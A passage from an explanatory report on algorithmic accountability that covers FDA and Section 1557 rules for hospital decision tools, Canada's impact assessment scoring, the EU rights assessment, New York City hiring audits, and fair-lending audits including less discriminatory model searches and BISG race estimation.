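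Much hospital software never undergoes FDA review. A 2016 statute exempts software for administrative tasks, such as billing and scheduling. It also exempts some decision support for clinicians, provided that the software does not analyse medical images or signals and that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that matches a patient's record to a published guideline can qualify fairly easily, but a neural network that gives only a risk score fits the exemption less well because clinicians can't see the basis for the score. The FDA's revised guidance, published in January 2026, is more permissive about some decision support. A hospital that builds a model to predict deterioration in its own patients may also never submit it for review, so a patient who learns that a model lacks FDA authorisation still knows little about whether anyone has tested it.

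Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also covers some of these tools. It bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals and many insurers. Since May 2025, a regulation under it has required these organisations to make reasonable efforts to find any patient care decision support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The duty falls on the deployer and applies to paper flowcharts as well as neural networks. The regulation does not prescribe a statistical test, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on the organisation's size and resources and on what the developer has told it.

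The duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, so a hospital can miss some tools that disadvantage a group. A model that predicts patients' needs from their past health spending may use no protected characteristic, yet still underestimate the needs of a group that has had less access to care. A hospital that searched for race and sex among the inputs would not find this model, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

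Hospitals often depend on vendors for the information that such a search requires. From January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 required developers of certified electronic health record software to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supplied, a disclosure sometimes called a model card. The items included the tool's intended use, training data, inputs and results on tests of validity and fairness, though the rule did not require those results to be good. In December 2025 the health department proposed another rule, HTI-5, which would remove the model card requirement as part of a wider reduction in certification duties. A hospital that needs this information is safer asking for it in the purchase contract than relying on the federal requirement.

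The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals can keep their accreditation without following it. It recommends that hospitals set up a governance structure, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor their performance after deployment and report safety events confidentially. It is closer to banks' model validation than the federal rules are, because it includes checking how a tool performs on a hospital's own patients.

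## What completed impact assessments and published audits contain

Canada publishes its departments' completed impact assessments, New York City requires employers to post summaries of their hiring audits, and the FDA posts summaries for many of the medical devices it authorises. Outsiders can therefore read what organisations write to comply with these rules. Banks and insurers rarely publish their own validation reports, so most of the public evidence comes from related fields.

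### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. As of May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The government's *Progress on AI in government* lists a June 2025 update that added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts.

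Most answers carry points. Answers about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and answers about safeguards to a mitigation score of at most 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more, gets a discount:

current score = 0.85 × raw impact score, if the mitigation score is 62 or more

current score = raw impact score, otherwise

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. Suppose a department plans to use a model to sort applications for a disability benefit and approve the clearest cases. Its answers might produce these invented scores:

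| Area | Questions | Maximum | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| **Raw impact score** | 65 | 169 | **92** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | 56 |
| **Mitigation score** | 41 | 77 | **63** |

The mitigation score is 82% of the maximum, so the department deducts 15% from 92 and gets 78.2. That is 46% of 169, which puts the system at Level II. With two fewer mitigation points, there would be no deduction and the system would score 54%, which is Level III.

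The level determines what the department must do next. The table combines the current score bands with requirements from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and the accountability of senior staff.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
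| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Outside review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Human role | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Special approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

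Two mitigation points therefore determine whether the hypothetical model may approve or refuse disability benefits without human involvement. The outside expert can be an academic or a contractor. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it. Alternatively, it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

The scoring has a few odd consequences. Departments are told to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but it means that not knowing the answer to a risk question can lower the risk score. If the benefits team lost eight risk points because it could not answer several questions about its data, its raw score would be 84, or just under 50%, and the system would be at Level II without any credit for mitigation. Adding up the areas also lets low scores in some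 offset high scores in others. A system with the maximum score for decision and impact, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points and also be at Level II. A real system is unlikely to score that way, but the example shows how much of the total comes from matters other than harm to the client.

The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, warns that misinterpreting scores from such tools can create new risks, especially if the tool comes with little guidance. The percentage is closer to a sorting rule than to the measurement of risk it resembles, and the government seems to use it mainly for sorting.

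The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which predates the 2025 changes to the questionnaire, covers a machine-learning system for managing the workload of employment insurance claims. The raw score was 30 and the mitigation score was 29, too low for the discount, and the system was rated Level I. The department therefore did not need a peer review or have to notify claimants. A reader can follow this reasoning and dispute it, for example by arguing that delaying a valid claim does more harm than the department assumed. But the scores don't show how often the model misclassifies a valid claim. The directive requires departments to test for bias separately, and secures the government's right to access and test proprietary software if an investigation or audit needs it.

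### The EU's rights assessment

From December 2027, some deployers of high-risk AI in the EU must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 of the AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lists six things the assessment must contain. It is not scored. A hypothetical bank that uses a credit score for personal loans might complete it as follows.

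| Required content | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The score approves or refuses loans under €20,000. Loan officers decide cases near the cut-off. |
| How long and how often | Every application, about 400 a day, for two years |
| Who is likely to be affected | Applicants, especially young people and recent immigrants with short credit histories |
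| Specific risks of harm to them | Refusing people who would repay but have little history; using postcode as a proxy for ethnic origin |
| Human oversight | Officers may override the score and must record why. A manager reviews overrides monthly. |
| What happens if the risks materialise | Refused applicants can have a person review the decision. A named executive can suspend the score. |

This answer is short but arguably covers every item. It omits the number of creditworthy immigrants the bank refuses, because Article 27 requires a description of the risks but no estimate of how often they occur. The bank must consider the information the model's provider supplies, which may include error rates, but the list doesn't require it to repeat those rates or measure its own. The supervising authority receives the results, but Article 27 doesn't require the bank to show them to applicants.

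The official template is not yet final. On 16 November 2026 the AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, released a draft questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27, and it is collecting comments until 15 January 2027. It also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, as the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final. Some credit models may not need an assessment for years, because the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the start date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

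Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a method for EU-funded researchers to judge how serious a risk is. They rate likelihood and severity separately for each right on a four-level scale, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. A grave risk of discrimination therefore remains visible even if the risk to privacy is trivial, whereas it might not with Canada's sum. However, two assessors may disagree about what counts as "high" and have no rule for settling it. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, advises the same researchers and states that the advice is not official EU guidance. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) contributed to the draft template and has also called for clear and consistent guidance.

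### Access to NHS medical images

Organisations that complete the Canadian and European forms judge their own systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed an assessment for the National Health Service (NHS) that gives other people a say. Companies and researchers would complete it to request images from a proposed National Medical Imaging Platform, for instance to train a diagnostic product, and the NHS could refuse the request.

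The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out seven stages. The applicants first complete a "reflexive exercise", writing down their system's purpose, whom it might harm and how. NHS staff then filter out unsuitable applications. At a participatory workshop, the remaining applicants present their project to patients and members of the public, who raise harms and benefits that the team may have missed. The applicants revise their assessment in response and submit it to a data access committee, which decides whether they get the images. The last two stages are publication and later updates.

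Suppose a company wants to train a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its engineers would probably think of false negatives. A patient at the workshop might point out that people who can't stand or lie still are often X-rayed with portable machines, which produce poorer images, and ask whether the model works on those images. If the company had no answer, the committee would have a reason to refuse or to impose conditions. This happens before training, when the data is still easy to change.

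The design drew on a literature review and twenty interviews, according to techUK's *Event round-up*, and at the time only Canada had used such assessments in practice. Computer Weekly's *NHS England works with Ada Lovelace Institute to tackle AI bias* reported that the NHS planned a pilot for both the imaging platform and an existing database of Covid-19 chest images. Slides by the research company Ipsos (2022) said the trial began in spring 2022 and was still under way that October. No results appear to have been published since, so it is unknown whether a workshop ever changed a product or whether the committee ever rejected anyone because of an assessment.

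### Summaries of authorised medical devices

When the FDA authorises a medical device, it usually publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the public documents for 130 AI devices. Manufacturers had tested nearly all of them only on previously collected data, and the documents for only 17 indicated that anyone had considered performance in demographic subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices. Fewer than 4% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and more than 80% left out their ages.

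A hospital with many elderly patients therefore often can't tell from the summary whether the manufacturer tested the device on elderly people. The summary is only an extract from a longer, confidential submission to the FDA, which may describe such tests. Reviews of this kind are good evidence of what buyers can check, but not of how well the devices work.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a natural experiment in mandatory publication. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their websites and notify candidates. The audit must report an impact ratio for each race and sex category, meaning the adverse impact ratio (AIR) with the highest-scoring group as the comparison. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may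 publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, for example as weighing the tool's output more heavily than any other criterion, and employers decide for themselves whether they meet the definition. An employer without an audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may not use one, and an outsider can't tell which. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents that do exist.

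For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. Some employers had erased an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real candidates. These data were often pooled from several employers, so readers couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there is too little historical data. In some of these, the auditor had generated candidates' scores with a random number function, so the ratios describe that function's output.

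In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The more troubling finding concerns candidates who had not stated their race or sex. Auditors leave them out of the ratios, and 83% of audits had some. In several, they outnumbered the candidates whose details were known. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these people could shift the results. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants of unknown group might all belong to it, then

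s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 known Black applicants and half of the white applicants. The published ratio would be 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. If another 20 applicants did not state their race, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 40 ÷ 120 to 60 ÷ 120, and the ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Across the audits that disclosed how many people had missing demographic data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which assigns all of those people to a single group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead distributed them in proportion to the people whose group was known, the share was 28%. Even so, the published ratios are much less certain than they look. A US lender would have the same difficulty with car loans, because it generally may not ask applicants for those loans their race.

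For tools that give candidates a score, the law requires the audit to report the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers interview half of their applicants. If an employer chooses from the top tenth, an audit could correctly report that two groups have equal shares above the median, yet miss that one has hardly anyone in the top tenth. Similarly, an audit that tests a credit model at a convenient midpoint could reveal little about refusals at the bank's real cut-off.

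Some auditors and vendors nonetheless drew broad conclusions. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most candidates. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring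 tools never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Anyone who read the documents carefully could have found the 17 potential problems, which is a point in favour of publication. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit audits to a central public archive in a standard format and keep old audits available. This would be a small burden on employers and would have saved the researchers much of their effort, but it would not fill in the missing data.

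### The paperwork objection

Critics say that assessments like these are paperwork that lets an organisation appear careful without changing what it does. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that this can happen because a law requiring companies to consider harm has to leave them discretion, since they know their systems best. Their lawyers and managers will then tend to interpret the duty in the way that disrupts the business least. Selbst still favours assessments, partly because regulators can learn from the documents how companies build these systems, even if writing them changes little at the company.

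Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argued the same year, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, that an "impact" is whatever the assessor decides to record, which may differ from the harm that people suffer. A bank could record differences in approval rates but not what happens to a family that is refused a loan and can't replace its car. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report by the same researchers for the research institute Data & Society, argued that an assessment produces accountability only if someone other than the assessor can judge it and impose consequences.

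Defenders of assessments reply that teams make different choices when they have to write the assessment early. A benefits team that must explain in the first month how claimants can appeal will probably build in a way to record the reasons for each decision, which is hard to add later. Consistent with this reasoning, Canada instructs departments to complete its questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into production, to confirm that the answers match what they built. The Danish Institute for Human Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) have similar hopes for their five-phase guide to the EU assessment. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes the guide's aim as meaningful governance rather than formal compliance.

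The reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Published documents can't supply much, because a finished assessment lists a system's safeguards without showing which ones the team would have built anyway. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out, neither of which is visible on the form. Selbst's more modest hope has better support. The Government of Canada compiled that register partly from completed assessments, so they have at least helped the public find out which systems exist.

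The objection is strongest against New York's law, under which no result, however bad, obliges an employer to do anything. It is weaker against Canada's scheme, where a high score means a human must make the final decision, although the department that would have to meet this requirement also fills in the form. It is weakest, at least on paper, against the NHS design, because a committee could refuse access to the images. The questionnaires that Canadian departments complete at the start of each project may hold useful evidence on whether writing an assessment early changes a system's design, but departments are asked to publish only the later version.

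## Audits of lending and insurance decisions from records

A lender's records list who applied, what the lender knew about them and what it decided. An auditor can use these records to measure a disparity, look for its source and test whether another model would reduce it. But they often omit applicants' race or some of the facts behind each decision, and either omission can reverse the auditor's conclusion.

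### A worked example

Suppose a bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in the comparison group and 180 of 400 in a protected group. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, so

AIR = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

This is below the four-fifths threshold, so the auditor checks whether chance could explain it. If both groups really had the same probability of approval, the best estimate of that probability would be the overall rate, 780 ÷ 1,400 = 0.557. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such groups would typically vary by chance, would be

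√(0.557 × 0.443 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.029

The observed difference of 0.15 is 5.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one in three million audits. With a tenth as many applicants and the same approval rates, the gap would be 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large in about one in nine audits.

A significant result means only that the gap is unlikely to be zero. Here the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.67 to 0.85, so the auditor can be confident that the bank approves the groups at different rates, but not that the underlying ratio is below 0.8. With a million applicants, even a ratio of 0.99 would be statistically significant. In interviews, practitioners told Black and colleagues that lenders therefore look for disparities that are both statistically and practically significant.

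Now suppose the bank's analysts propose an alternative model.

| | Original model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group approved | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Protected group approved | 180 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| AIR | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Gap in standard errors | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| AUC | 0.780 | 0.775 |

The alternative clears the four-fifths threshold, although a significant gap remains. Its lower AUC means it misranks five more of every 1,000 defaulter-repayer pairs. Whether it is an LDA depends on whether that loss of accuracy matters to the bank, and lenders vary widely in how much they tolerate. The online lender Upstart and an outside monitor could not agree on this point.

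AUC is a poor measure of what the bank would lose by switching to the alternative model, because it covers every possible cut-off and the bank uses only one. The number of additional defaults would be more useful, but the bank has no repayment records for applicants the original model refused. The 20 extra approvals are a net figure, so the alternative might approve 50 protected applicants whom the original refused and refuse 30 whom the original approved. Those 30 would have a reasonable complaint.

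### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The traditional search method is to drop variables one at a time. An analyst removes one input, such as time at current address, retrains the model, checks how the AIR and accuracy changed, and moves on to the next. Most of the practitioners who described their searches to Black and colleagues relied mainly on this method.

Dropping the few variables that contribute most to a disparity seems to work badly for machine-learning models. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested tools from seven technology companies and open-source tools on credit models that included logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. Some companies recommended dropping these variables, but doing so did not significantly improve fairness and made the models considerably less accurate. This is likely because a model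 with many correlated inputs can reconstruct much of a missing variable from the others.

More automated methods did better in the same study, and their improvements held on data with a different mix of applicants. One method builds the disparity into training, so that the model minimises

prediction error + λ × disparity

where λ sets how much the disparity counts. Training the model repeatedly with different values of λ produces a menu, from the most accurate model to the least discriminatory. Another method tries many combinations of variables and settings without using any information about race, after which a separate compliance team can measure the disparity of each candidate. Many US lenders would feel safer with the second method, because they fear that using race to build a model, even a fairer one, counts as disparate treatment. No single tool was best for every type of model and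 every measure of disparity.

A lender can also use model multiplicity by retraining the same type of model many times with different random choices and keeping the least discriminatory one that is accurate enough. A few of the practitioners interviewed described building thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls a search within one type of model "vertical" and proposes adding a "horizontal" search across types, using mortgage lending as its case study.

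*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, because many different models can perform the same task equally well (model multiplicity). But the lowest disparity among 100 models is partly due to chance. The model that achieves it may suit the particular applicants in the test data and do no better than the others on next year's applicants.

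Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, measured how much of a reduction in disparity carries over to new records. They retrained models on random samples of the training data, chose the one out of 100 with the lowest disparity on one set of records, and tested it on another. On a large dataset used to predict who earns over $50,000, the reductions carried over. The gap in selection rates fell by about one percentage point for random forests (models that average many decision trees), with a slight gain in performance, and by 4.5 points for single decision trees. On a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, the initial gap was tiny and did not fall significantly.

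Even when the search worked, it often missed the best candidate. For the random forests on the income data, the chosen model had the lowest disparity of the 100 on new data only 37% of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves fairer. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish lenders for this, which seems right, since punishment would encourage them not to search at all.

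They also show why a court can't define a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) by performance on existing data alone. A rule could approve only the people in the old records who repaid, plus everyone who has applied since. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless for assessing future applicants. Someone therefore has to judge whether a proposed alternative would work on those applicants, and simpler models deserve more trust because they are less likely to have memorised the data.

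Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, replaced random retraining with an exhaustive search for the linear model with the smallest disparity that makes no more errors of either kind than the original model. The two kinds of error are refusing people who would repay and approving people who would default. If the search finishes without finding an improvement, this proves that no linear model in the class offers one for that data. They ran 18 audits, covering three public datasets, two types of original model and three economic scenarios, and found a less discriminatory model in all of them. The gains held on new data in 15. In one audit, the gap in wrongful refusals between people with thin and full credit files fell from 13.9% to 3.3%. The result of 18 out of 18 is a little generous, because when the original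 model was a random forest they allowed each error rate to rise by half a percentage point. They report that without that allowance there would be no alternative to the random forests on the German data.

Lenders should choose deliberately among models that are about equally accurate. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues found that a model drawn at random from a set of such models was much less fair than the fairest one in the set. Their set includes every possible pattern of decisions, some of which no training method would produce, so the difference is an upper limit on what a lender could achieve. They advise a lender to search for the fairest model within the largest loss of accuracy its business can accept, and to expect to use all of that allowance.

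Lenders reasonably ask when they may stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat this as a comparison of costs and benefits. If training one more model costs *c* and a unit reduction in disparity is worth *b*, the lender can stop once

*b* × expected reduction from one more model ≤ *c*

The lender doesn't know the expected reduction, so the researchers' algorithm calculates an upper bound on it from the models trained so far. The lender can show this bound to a court. In tests on three public datasets, including one of mortgages, after about 60 models each further model brought an improvement of only hundredths of a percent. The algorithm usually stopped tens of models later than it needed to. Training a model cost about $0.00004, so lenders using small models can't cite the expense as a reason not to search.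 The researchers warn that lenders have far more data than the 3,000 records used in each run, which would make each model more expensive to train and retrained models more alike.

These studies support a weaker claim than the one in *The Legal Duty*. Searching takes few resources for ordinary credit models and often finds an improvement, but the improvement may be slight, and nearly all the evidence comes from small public datasets. A lender could also abuse multiplicity by reporting whichever result looked best. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites evidence that fairness measures vary substantially between training runs, and that design and evaluation choices can give a single model very different fairness scores. An auditor should ask how many models the lender trained and which data it used to choose between them.

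An applicant who sues usually has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) exists, without access to the lender's model or computing power. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, derive a formula for the best trade-off between accuracy and disparity at a given model size. A claimant could train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them and extrapolate to the lender's large one. The lender would still have to provide a sample of its training data and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. So far the researchers have tested the method only on synthetic data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of the hypothesis that no LDA exists, designed for records in which some outcomes are missing. Failing to reject that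 hypothesis would not prove that no LDA exists, particularly when there are few applicants.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

All of these calculations require the auditor to know each applicant's group, but US lenders generally can't ask applicants their race outside mortgage lending. They have commonly estimated it instead with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* set out in 2014. Health researchers developed BISG to study disparities in care. *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (Elliott, Morrison and colleagues, 2009) tested it on 1.9 million members of a health plan and found that its estimates correlated highly with members' self-reported race.

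BISG combines census data on surnames with census data on neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(race | area) ÷ P(race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results so that they add up to 1. *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016), a critique by the consultancy Edgeworth Economics, uses the example of a Ms Smith who lives in a particular neighbourhood of Washington, D.C.

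| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| People named Smith in the 2000 census | 73% | 22% |
| Residents of her neighbourhood | 67.2% | 11.7% |
| US population | 64% | 12% |
| Surname × neighbourhood ÷ US population | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Estimated probability | 74.7% | 20.4% |

The other racial groups bring the total to about 1.03, and dividing by this total gives the last row. Ms Smith's probability of being Black is well above the Black share of her neighbourhood, which is 11.7%. That share is close to the national one, so her address adds little information and the estimate depends mostly on her surname. Some surnames are much more informative. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives an 81% probability of being Hispanic for a person named Diaz in one Californian postcode.

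An auditor who uses BISG correctly counts Ms Smith as 0.747 of a white applicant and 0.204 of a Black one, then adds up these fractions across all applicants. In the CFPB's own test, the sum overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4%, according to Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026). Some auditors instead assign people to a group only if their probability of belonging to it is at least 80%. Ms Smith would then belong to no group, and the audit would be based mostly on people who have distinctive surnames or live in segregated neighbourhoods.

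BISG assumes that, within a racial group, surnames don't depend on where people live. This is false where families of the same national origin cluster together. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) reduces the problem by using state voter files, which show how common each surname is in each area. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files leave out many rarer minority surnames. Car lenders disputed the method from the start. After checking BISG against about half of the US credit population, *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) concluded that the available data were not good enough to test for disparate impact.

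Errors in estimating applicants' race distort the measured disparity. Suppose the estimates for the bank above, whose true AIR is 0.75, put 80 of the 400 protected applicants in the comparison group and 80 comparison applicants in the protected group. If these errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, mixing the groups brings their apparent approval rates closer together, to 48% and 58.8%. The AIR rises to 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the true ratio fails it.

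The mistakes may also be related to who gets a loan. The 80 misplaced protected applicants probably live in mostly white neighbourhoods and may be richer than the other 320. If the bank approved 60% of these 80 but only 45% of the 80 misplaced comparison applicants, the apparent approval rates are 42% for the protected group and 61.2% for the comparison group, and the AIR falls to 0.69. An auditor with only the estimates can't tell which of these situations applies.

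*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) reports that, in practice, BISG errors generally make disparities look smaller. The paper's correction assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. On North Carolina voter records, which record race, the correction reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption is plausible for a model that doesn't use names, but it would fail if loan officers treated people with foreign-sounding names worse, which a lending audit might be trying to detect.

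*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) extends this work to credit approvals. The EU has taken the more direct approach of allowing companies, since July 2026, to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in an AI system (IT Finanzmagazin, *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr*, 2026). They must pseudonymise the data, restrict access to it, delete it after the check and document why they needed it. The permission helps a bank only if it holds such data or can persuade its customers to supply it.

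### Mortgage refusals with and without credit scores

Missing credit scores can matter as much as missing information on race. Suppose an auditor obtains credit scores for the same 1,400 applicants and groups the applicants into two score bands.

| | Comparison group approved | Protected group approved |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 560 of 800 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Low scores | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
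| All applicants | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |

Within each score band, the bank approves both groups at the same rate. The whole gap comes from the protected group having a larger share of low scores. An auditor without the scores might have wrongly accused the bank of treating equally qualified people differently. The AIR is still 0.75, and the table doesn't establish that the score predicts default accurately for both groups, or that the bank could not have used a less discriminatory measure.

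*The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*, published in 2021 by the non-profit news organisation The Markup, analysed more than two million American applications for conventional loans to buy a home. The applications were from 2019, and the data came from records that lenders must publish. The
analysis compared applicants of different races while holding 17 factors constant, including income, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants. The figure was 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 40% for Latino applicants. Lenders' trade associations criticised the analysis for leaving out credit scores, which regulators withhold from the public data to protect borrowers' privacy.

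Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo, economists in the Federal Reserve system, used confidential data on mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019 in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022). The data included credit scores and recommendations from automated underwriting systems, the software from government-sponsored mortgage companies that lenders use to check whether a loan qualifies. The software doesn't consider race. Minority applicants had lower credit scores on average, borrowed more relative to the value of the home and were less likely to receive a favourable recommendation. These differences explained most of the gap in refusal rates, leaving one to two percentage points unexplained.

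The economists also used the recommendations to check whether their data was missing any risk factors. When they tried to explain the recommendations with the same risk factors they had used for the lenders' decisions, a racial gap remained, even though the software was not given anyone's race. The software must therefore have used risk factors that were missing from the economists' data, and loan officers probably knew about them too. Some of the remaining gap of one or two points in the lenders' decisions is thus unlikely to be discrimination. The economists concluded that unequal treatment plays a smaller role than earlier research suggested.

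The results differ less than they seem, because The Markup reported relative differences and the economists reported percentage points. If lenders reject 5% of white applicants with a certain profile, a rate 80% higher is 9%, a gap of four points. The economists' data is clearly better for deciding whether lenders treat equally risky people differently, so their answer to that question should carry more weight. But their answer doesn't settle whether the software has an unjustified disparate impact. If credit scores understate the reliability of people who have always paid rent on time but never borrowed, controlling for those scores hides the resulting disparity. Neither study covers people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

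Deciding what to control for is partly a judgement about which reasons for refusal are legitimate. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate this with 10,000 synthetic applicants. In one version, gender affects credit scores and debts but has no direct effect on the outcome, and the model approves 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women. In another, age acts as a proxy for gender, and the rates are 30.6% and 20.9%. An auditor would struggle to tell the two versions apart from these approval rates alone. The paper's measure, which counts only the effects that pass through forbidden routes, is zero in the first version and 0.39 in the second. But this measure relies on a correct diagram of what causes what. In a third version, with direct discrimination, leaving one arrow out of the diagram reduced the measure from 0.43 to 0.01.

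Researchers who test language models as underwriters can avoid the problem of missing facts by inventing applications that differ only in race, which auditors of past decisions cannot do.

### Prices

A lender may approve two people and charge one of them more. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace, studies this using mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two large government-sponsored companies guarantee many US mortgages against default. Their fee to the lender depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Because the guarantee leaves the lender with almost no default risk, risk can't justify charging one borrower more than another in the same credit score and loan-to-value brackets.

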